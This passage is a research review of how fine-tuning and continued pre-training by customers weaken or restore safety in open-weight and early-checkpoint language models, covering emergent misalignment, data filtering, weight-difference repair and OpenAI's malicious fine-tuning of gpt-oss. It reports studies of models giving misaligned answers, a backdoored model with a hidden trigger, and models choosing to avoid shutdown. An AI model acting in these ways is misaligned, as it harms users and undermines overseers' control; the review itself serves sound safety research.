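General safety tests can miss dangers specific to a particular field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces 1,100 high-risk medical queries in ten categories. General models, medical models and separate filter models all failed on some of them, in different ways. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), four off-the-shelf models with general safety tuning tended to comply with a sample request that was seriously dangerous in healthcare.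 A medical company that preserved all of the original refusals would therefore still have needed to make its model safer for medical use.

In comparisons between released models, a medical model's low safety score suggests that further training eroded its safety behaviour only if it was trained from a finished assistant. The II-Medical comparison is useful because it pairs each medical model with the model it was directly trained from.

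*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines small fine-tuned models shared on Hugging Face, including models for coding and security. A company can download one of these and reuse it without repeating the original safety tuning, often with an incomplete account of how the last person trained it. The company then has to decide whether to use, block or try to patch a model that is at least two steps removed from the one the original developer tested for safety.

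### Emergent misalignment

Further training can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow training task "emergent misalignment".

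In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the answers therefore seems to matter more than the flaws themselves. The misaligned model still refused many harmful requests that a model fine-tuned to comply would have accepted, so a company that tested only refusals could have missed the misalignment.

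Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters. These datasets resemble what a specialist company might own more closely than insecure code does.

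The most relevant follow-up for early checkpoints comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment also appears in models without safety training. Loss of safety tuning therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the effect can also occur when a customer starts from an early checkpoint. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse it.

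It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. The researchers trained models on questions with consistently bad answers, whereas a company's archive usually mixes good and bad material. Continued pre-training on raw documents may also have different effects from training on questions and answers. A bank with years of poor investment advice in its files would still have good reason to test its model on subjects other than investment.

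### Starting without refusals

The most useful experiment for a Forge customer would be to train a base model and its finished version on the same specialist data, then compare their safety. Such comparisons are rare, but *InferAligner* (2024) includes one using Llama 2. Specialist models trained from Llama 2 Chat largely kept its harmlessness. Those trained from the base model needed added protection, and the paper compares several kinds, including 100 safe examples in the training data and reminders in the prompt.

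*InferAligner* uses the safety-tuned model to guide the base-derived one while it answers. This is possible because both come from the same base model, so they have the same design and much the same internal workings. In principle, the original developer's finished model could help protect a customer's model without changing the customer's weights. But the experiment is almost three years old and covers only one family of models, so it is weak evidence about the products companies sell now.

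Cisco built its Foundation-Sec models by continuing the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on cybersecurity text and later teaching it to follow instructions, without any dedicated safety tuning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) nonetheless gives the instruction-following model a pass rate of 95.00% on HarmBench, a standard test with harmful requests, where a higher rate is safer. Meta's own finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.75%, and a Cisco version that reasons before answering scored 93.00%.

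Those scores depend partly on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Cisco used one with its own models but lists none for Meta's, and it credits "system-level safety instructions" for the reasoning model's result. An operator who replaces the system prompt may lose that protection, whereas refusals trained into the weights would remain. The scores show that a model can behave fairly safely without inheriting the vendor's safety tuning, but not that it would do so in somebody else's product.

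*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a customer adds the missing stage. The experiment starts from a checkpoint saved after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, and splits it three ways:

- The first copy goes straight to fine-tuning.
- Another first trains on 500 million more tokens of web text.
- The last trains on 500 million tokens that include safety-related material.

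All three models then received the same fine-tuning data, which included safety examples. Afterwards they refused 87.6%, 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests, so at this point the continued pre-training seemed to have made no difference to how well safety tuning worked.

All three models refused less often after the next stage, preference training. The web-text model's refusal rate fell about 5.6 points less than that of the model with no extra pre-training, and the safety-text model's fell about 13.8 points less. A customer who tested the models right after safety tuning would have thought them equally safe, so the test after the final round of training matters most. The result also suggests that material in pre-training can make later safety tuning more durable, which the next section discusses.

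### Mixing in safety data

The simplest way to protect refusals is to include examples of them in the customer's training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, and it helped only partly. Training without safety examples raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000.

Later experiments had better results. *SafeMERGE* (2025) gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on two tasks, school mathematics and questions about medical research, with different numbers of safety examples mixed in. "Harmfulness" is the score on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, and lower scores are safer.

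| Safety examples | Harmfulness after maths training | Maths score | Harmfulness after medical training | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 76.9 | 18.9 | 78.3 |
| 500 | 14.4 | 76.8 | 15.1 | 77.9 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 | 77.2 | 12.5 | 78.1 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 77.4 | 11.8 | 78.5 |

Increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,500 cut harmful answers by about a third without reducing performance on the customer's task. Most of the reduction came from the earlier increases, and a good deal of harmful behaviour remained even with 2,500 examples. The scores do not measure refusals of harmless requests, which are the usual problem with too much safety data.

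These experiments somewhat support Amazon's claim about data mixing, if Amazon's datasets contain refusals, but they all started from finished models. The 87–90% refusal rate in *Similar Models Learn Differently* is better evidence for an early checkpoint.

### Adding the weight difference

A less obvious method treats safety tuning as something one can subtract from one model and add to another. As before, M0 is the early checkpoint, M the original developer's finished model and C the customer's model. The repaired model is

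C′ = C + λ × (M − M0)

The calculation applies to each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in M0 and 0.34 in M, so post-training raised it by 0.04. If the customer's training lowered the same weight to 0.25, adding the whole difference brings it to 0.29. The number λ sets how much of the difference to add, so a value of 1 adds all of it and 0.5 adds half. The calculation requires no training and takes minutes.

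Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chat Vector*, tested this method in almost exactly the situation of a Forge customer. They continued pre-training Llama 2's base model on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Llama 2 Chat and the original base model. The resulting model could follow instructions in Chinese and produced less toxic text, although it had received no safety tuning in Chinese.

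The difference contains everything that post-training taught M, including its conversational style. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to isolate the safety part by removing the safety from a copy of a safety-tuned model and using the difference between the two models. Adding this difference to models that fine-tuning had made less safe cut their harmfulness from 18.6% to 5.1% when the fine-tuning had changed only a small set of added weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% when it had changed all the weights. The models kept most of their performance on the new task. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective version, which merges only some of a model's layers with those of a safety-tuned model.

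The method depends on the customer's changes and the safety changes not interfering much with each other. That is a reasonable assumption after light fine-tuning. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens of new text, C may differ so much from M0 that the old correction no longer works, and only a test would show whether it does. Anyone can download both versions of an open-weight model such as Llama and do the subtraction, but Amazon keeps the weights of every Nova model private, so a Forge customer would need Amazon to do it.

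### A fresh round of safety tuning

The most thorough remedy is to repeat the safety tuning on the customer's model. This is the natural choice for early checkpoints, since the customer has to do some post-training anyway. The models that Neuwinger and colleagues trained show that outsiders can do safety tuning well.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers did their own safety tuning on the Llama-2-7B base model because vendors keep their methods private. They trained it on 52,000 general conversations mixed with varying amounts of safety data. Further fine-tuning weakened the model's new refusals more when the safety data resembled the later task data. A customer planning several rounds of training could therefore choose safety examples that differ from its later task data, or leave the safety tuning until last.

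Other experiments start from finished models whose refusals were deliberately removed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses such models to study how to teach safety from scratch, and finds that introducing the examples in stages helps. On the original Llama 3 8B, which still had its refusals, ordinary preference training gave harmful-response rates of 0.0%, 6.7% and 0.7% on three tests, which left little to improve. A model with its refusals removed resembles an early checkpoint in that one respect, but has been through the rest of post-training and can already act as an assistant.

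### The NVIDIA–Microsoft guidance

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias) and 30 more specific types, according to Markovic (2026) in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

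NVIDIA and Microsoft warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safety tuning without affecting its performance on tasks. The loss is easy to overlook if a company tests only whether the new model does its job. They also note that providers of closed models often supply filters and monitoring, while open-weight models often come without them, so the company running the model has to add its own.

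One recommendation is to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, by checking a cryptographic signature against the publisher's. Testing behaviour alone is not enough, as Qi and colleagues showed by training a model that gave the worst grade of harmful answer to only 4.2% of plain requests but to 63.3% of requests containing a hidden trigger. That model would have passed an ordinary safety test. However, a signature shows only that a file is the one the publisher released. Once a customer trains the model further, the result is a new file that the publisher never signed.

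On 1 December, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools to go with the guidance. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes it as a collection of shared risk definitions, tests and post-training methods. A company is meant to pick a model, test it, train it against the weaknesses it finds, and test it again. Cisco contributed tools for checking things such as code security, personal data and a model's origin. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on monitors that look for harmful intentions in a model's internal activity, so that operators could act on what the monitors find as well as on refusals.

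### Nemotron before and after

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, applied this procedure to NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models and published the results in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). Scale has an interest in the outcome because it sells this kind of training to businesses and government agencies (*Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*, 2026). It also wrote most of the tests itself.

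Scale gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses a model on a closed network. The analyst asks for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. There is no provider's filter, so the model itself has to answer the first request and decline the second. Scale therefore tested each model on requests it should refuse and on similar ones it should answer.

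To study dangerous requests, Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and used its own FORTRESS test, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. To study profiling, where a user asks a model to sort people by traits such as religion or national origin, Scale trained a different model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, and wrote 260 requests, each with a lawful version of the same task. In the table, "Thinking" means that the model reasons before it answers.

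| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, risk score on dangerous requests, thinking on (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Lightning, the same, thinking off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Lightning, over-refusal of harmless look-alikes, thinking on | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Bolt, profiling requests declined | 8% | 59% |
| Bolt, lawful versions completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Bolt, planted instructions to waste tokens ignored | 47% | 93% |

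With thinking on, the training cut Lightning's risk score by about 40%, but the model refused roughly 20 more of the 500 harmless prompts. Scale reports that the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, lowered the score to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages lowered it another 5.5 points and made the model refuse more harmless requests. A company that cares more about helpfulness could stop after the first stage. Lightning's score on a graduate-level science test did not drop.

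Turning thinking on improved safety more than the training did. The original Lightning with thinking on (25.8) was safer than the trained one with thinking off (38.1). Thinking takes time and money, so an operator might well turn it off, and the model would then be much less safe than the operator would expect from Scale's headline number.

The profiling training took 27 hours of processor time and cost only about $186, not counting the work of writing the test and the training data. Bolt declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas not in its training data, which suggests that it generalised beyond the examples. But it still failed to decline about four in ten profiling requests overall. Scale also found slightly more refusals of harmless requests on one other test.

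Scale hardened two models against different risks, so no single model had all the gains. Both were NVIDIA's released versions, with whatever safety tuning NVIDIA had given them. The results show that a customer can strengthen a finished model at modest cost. They are a reasonable guide to methods and testing for a model built from an early checkpoint, but not to the scores it would reach.

Scale has also trained Lightning as a research agent that searches the web and gathers evidence. This version scored 7 to 11 points higher than the released model on four research tests and retained its general knowledge and reasoning ability. Scale's announcement doesn't include a FORTRESS score for it. The score of 15.3 is for its sibling model, so a buyer of the research agent would have to run the test again.

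## Filtering the pre-training data: safety that is already in the early checkpoint

An early checkpoint rarely refuses requests, but a customer's model built on it inherits the effects of its pre-training data. If the developer removed material about biological weapons before training began, the customer's model starts without that knowledge, even if the customer skips the developer's safety tuning. Pre-training data filtering is therefore the main technical safeguard that a pre-alignment checkpoint can carry. It limits what the model can do, so even if the model tries to answer a dangerous question, it lacks the information to do so.

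### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of this kind of filtering. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the choice of text. The filtering was meant to keep models ignorant of "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but that someone would need before attempting a biological attack. Using a proxy let the team publish its results without revealing anything dangerous.

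The full filter had four steps:

1. A language model went through scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. According to the accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the list had about 6,000 terms.
2. A program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and kept those with few or none. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed.
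3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged whether each remaining document really contained the proxy knowledge.
4. The researchers removed the documents that the classifier flagged and made up the difference with other text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The "strong" filter left out the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pre-training but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96%. Even using the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

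The table gives the results. In the multiple-choice test, the model sees all four answers together, while in the separate-answer test it rates each one without seeing the others. General knowledge is the average score on four standard tests.

| Filter | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, separate answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
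| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either test of proxy knowledge. The strong filter reduced the model's score to that level on the separate-answer test. On the multiple-choice test, even the weak filter removed only half of the model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from spotting clues in the answers. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filters hardly reduced the model's general knowledge, although they removed a good deal of harmless text.

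A customer also needs to know which training stages used filtered data. If the developer filtered only the mid-training data, a customer who started from the pre-trained checkpoint would get a model trained on unfiltered text.

### How much further training the gap withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The models' scores rose but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. By comparison, circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, lost its effect after only a little of the same training.

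They also trained the models on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for an ordinary customer's harmless data. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, while the filtered models learned no more of the proxy knowledge than before. This is an advantage over refusals, which training on harmless data can erode.

EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists further training, and does not expect it to hold however much good data is used. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the model's original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data is the bigger obstacle, because the papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble. That expense should slow down an amateur,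 but a specialist company may already have the data in its archive.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the durability of filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

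Another of their results matters more for well-meaning customers. When they trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, it recovered 63% of its lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of measurements. Permitted data from a related subject can therefore partly restore an ability that filtering removed, which the test with Wikipedia text could not have shown. An unfiltered model given the same training still performed much better.

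### Knowledge the model can look up

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Many companies connect their models to a search engine or an internal document store, which would supply such text automatically.

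Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model on the missing material and gave it the abstract. They also suggest that providers that keep their weights private could benefit from leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model, storing it in a database, and giving access only to trusted users.

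Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that removing an entire scientific or engineering field can give durable protection, while removing a niche topic does not. Filtering out toxic text does not reliably produce a polite model either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns precise facts from a few documents but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

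### Does it work in larger models?

Several experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, was much less effective and only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

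Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by AE Studio and Anthropic, also reports it, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. As an alternative to filtering, the study proposes training the model to concentrate each sensitive subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. A seller could then give a vetted virology company the virology module and withhold the cybersecurity module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method designed to cope with harmful text that the labelling missed.

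But all of these models are small by commercial standards, and the evidence from larger ones is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the pre-training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger of which has 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same reduction in biology data. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the filtering had no obvious effect. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is not as clean as those in *Deep Ignorance*, but it is one of the few that involve a widely used model.

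Larger models may also learn more from the few harmful documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality, reports that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. If so, they might extract harmful information from such text too. The finding also gives developers a commercial reason to remove less data.

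Findings conflict on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

### Pre-training text about AI

Developers can add text to the pre-training data as well as remove it. The previous section described a model whose refusals lasted better because its continued pre-training had included safety-related text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects its behavior. They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and varied only the text about AI. In each of thousands of scenarios, the models then chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

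The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. On questions from sources the researchers had not used to write the documents, the three models chose the misaligned action 40%, 22% and 6% of the time, respectively. After post-training, when the prompt told the models to behave well, the model with the added documents still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

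An early checkpoint can therefore carry a tendency to behave well, though a customer could change it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a final billion tokens of continued pre-training, half of which were the invented documents. Adding documents about misbehaving AI at the same stage made the base model behave worse. Most company archives contain little about AI, but a science-fiction publisher training on its own archive would have good reason to repeat the test.

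Choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent, so these scores may not predict what a model does with real tools. Adding the documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### A chemistry company's archive

Suppose a pesticide maker continues training a pre-trained checkpoint on 20 billion tokens of laboratory reports, patents and toxicology studies. The checkpoint's developer had removed text about chemical weapons from the pre-training data. The developer's assurance has several parts, and the company's data affects each one differently.

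| Developer's statement | After the company's training | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| We removed this material from our pre-training text | Still true, but does not cover the archive | Run the same filter on the archive |
| The model does poorly on questions about it | Possibly no longer true | Repeat the test on the new model |
| The gap withstands a stated amount of further training | Holds only for similar data, up to that amount | Compare the flagged part of the archive with what the developer tested |

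The second statement is the most likely to stop being true after training on the archive. If just 2% of the archive overlapped with the removed material, that would be 400 million tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to reverse the filter. The comparison is rough, because their text was about biology and they had chosen it for its relevance, but the company would be doing something similar by accident. Even if it removed every overlapping document, the rest of its chemistry text might partly restore the missing knowledge, as happened with the non-viral proteins.

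The gap may also be small to begin with. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the model's score on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, and it did no significant harm to other abilities. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects this customer is paying for. A developer that sells to chemical companies therefore has to filter narrowly, and Casper and colleagues' review suggests that narrow filtering is less durable. Chen and colleagues left the effect of further training to future work.

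The company should test its model before teaching it to refuse, so that refusals do not distort the scores. It should ask the original checkpoint and its own model the same questions to see what the company's training added, then repeat the test with its document search on. A chemical company may not have the right questions or want to own them, so the original developer or a specialist evaluator could run the test and report only the scores.

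If the model has learned too much, the company could train again without the flagged documents and store those documents in a database that only certain staff can search. This follows O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion for private models. It would keep the knowledge out of the weights, but staff with access would still need monitoring.

The company would also have to teach its model to refuse, and filtering can complicate that. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed learned this about twice as well as the unfiltered one, but the model trained on data with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a filtered model learns to refuse by telling familiar text from unfamiliar text. If they are right, a company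 that has just made its model familiar with chemistry could lose the advantage of token filtering, and it should include ordinary chemistry questions when it tests for unnecessary refusals.

### What providers disclose

Before doing any of this, the company would need to know what the developer removed, and few developers give enough detail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the filtering in one sentence. OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", but does not say how much text it removed. Amazon lists the removal of unsafe material from training data among its safeguards for Nova, and a Forge customer would need the same details from Amazon.

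General wording can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists filtering "for harmful content" as part of Reflection's safety work. The details mention sexual content and personal data, and Reflection says that future filtering will detect individual harms. A customer who read only the general description might assume that Beam's training data contained no text about weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had measured success. A year later, Casper and colleagues wrote that model cards still often lack such information. EleutherAI mentions competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons for companies to withhold these details. A complete list of blocked terms could also guide people to dangerous material, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they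 had filtered out for a similar reason.

A developer can be specific without publishing such a list. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, disclosed that they had excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. This allowed outside researchers to design tests around that gap, as in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). The developer of a language model could state which topics it filtered, at which training stages, and what share of documents it removed.

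Customers would also need test results for the model itself, because a filter's accuracy is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier recognised harmful documents very well in a test with artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on real pre-training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model with no filtering. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of two models that differ only in the filter. Training a second frontier model would cost too much, but a developer could afford a smaller pair. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, a tiny fraction of what a large developer uses.

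The developer could also run its filter on the customer's data. For example, AWS could offer to scan a Forge customer's archive automatically and return a list of flagged documents before training starts. The customer would not need to see the blocked terms, and nobody at AWS would need to read the archive.

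## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing in advance what a customer could make of a model

Besides filtering what a model learns, a developer can do the further training itself and measure how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It imitated a harmful customer by training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this "malicious fine-tuning". The resulting assurance is that even if someone determined to misuse the model trains it further, it should score no higher than a certain level on tests of these capabilities.

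### How OpenAI set up the test

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of post-training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint and made one version that refused almost no unsafe requests but was otherwise about as capable as before. For biology, it also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer expert questions from public and internal collections. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning methods as for its own reasoning models, so it was simulating an attacker with better techniques than most real attackers would have.

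OpenAI then made two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards at that level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second comparison was with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to find out whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download.

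### What the fine-tuned models could do

The table compares the biology version with human experts and with o3 on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores are OpenAI's reference points and do not all represent the average expert.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
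| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

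In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early.

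In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It acknowledged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, but considered the added risk small. Both conclusions contributed to its decision to release the weights.

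### Why the result can outlast refusals

Scores measured without refusals are the better guide to a customer's model, and the long-form questions are a clear example. The released gpt-oss scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts.

A worst-case test covers training that adds abilities as well as training that removes refusals. Suppose OpenAI tries every kind of training that a customer might do, within some limits, and the most dangerous resulting model scores 42. A customer who stays within those limits should then get a model that scores 42 or less. This assurance doesn't depend on the model refusing anything, so it survives the loss of safety tuning.

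OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it later fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that classify content according to a written policy. It trained them "without any additional biological or cybersecurity data" and concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates applied to them too. A bank that fine-tuned gpt-oss on customer-service transcripts could make the same argument, but a vaccine company that fine-tuned it on laboratory records could not, because those records would be additional biological data.

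Nobody can try every kind of training, so someone else might reach a higher score than OpenAI did. In the model card, OpenAI says that its cybersecurity results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", since better tools or methods could raise them. Treating such a score as an upper limit assumes that OpenAI tried harder, or had better methods, than any customer will. That assumption is fair for most customers, but less so for a specialist company with data that OpenAI never had.

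### How a customer can leave the tested range

Take an invented test on which 50 marks the danger threshold. A developer spends $2 million on training with 100 million tokens of specialist biology text, and its model reaches 42. Suppose each tenfold increase in specialist text adds 4 points:

highest score ≈ 42 + 4 × log₁₀(tokens of specialist text ÷ 100 million)

A customer with 1 billion tokens would reach 46, still below the threshold, while one with 20 billion would reach about 51 and cross it. If each tenfold increase in tokens added only 2 points, the customer with 20 billion would reach only about 47. The developer's single result of 42 is compatible with both outcomes. To show customers which one to expect, the developer would have to repeat the test with different amounts of data and publish the trend.

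Training a model with as many active parameters as Beam on the customer's 20 billion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a processor costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that training would cost about $4,000. This is far below the developer's spending limit, but 20 billion tokens is far above its data limit.

More computing power for reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. If each tenfold increase in spending added 6 points, a customer who spent $50 million would also just cross the threshold. Real gains are hard to predict. OpenAI's cybersecurity training barely helped, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam's capabilities kept improving as Reflection added reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off.

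The same reasoning applies to the other assumptions behind OpenAI's result.

| Assumption | In OpenAI's test | When the bound stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A near-final checkpoint | The customer starts from an early checkpoint and adds different post-training |
| Method | Mostly reinforcement learning | The customer continues pre-training on raw text |
| Data | Relatively small collections | The customer has a large specialist archive |
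| Compute | Millions of dollars | The customer spends much more |
| Tools | A browser and, for hacking, a terminal with common security tools, in a simple set-up | The customer adds other specialist software or several cooperating agents |
| Comparison | o3 and open-weight models from mid-2025 | Newer models change what counts as added risk |

OpenAI did not test continued pre-training. This method matters most for early checkpoints, which companies like Amazon recommend to customers with large volumes of raw text. OpenAI lists the omission among the study's limitations because many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge, and restoring the documents it had filtered out might raise the scores further. But OpenAI also argues that adding biology text might not bring quick gains, since roughly halving the text from several biology datasets in pre-training had no obvious effect on gpt-oss. This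 evidence is indirect, and a short trial of continued pre-training would have been more convincing.

Starting from an earlier checkpoint could also make a customer's model less dangerous than the version OpenAI tested. The near-final gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason and use tools. A customer who does only light post-training on a pre-trained checkpoint may never match those skills. OpenAI's result is therefore more reassuring about a customer with few resources than about one that combines a specialist archive with a serious post-training programme.

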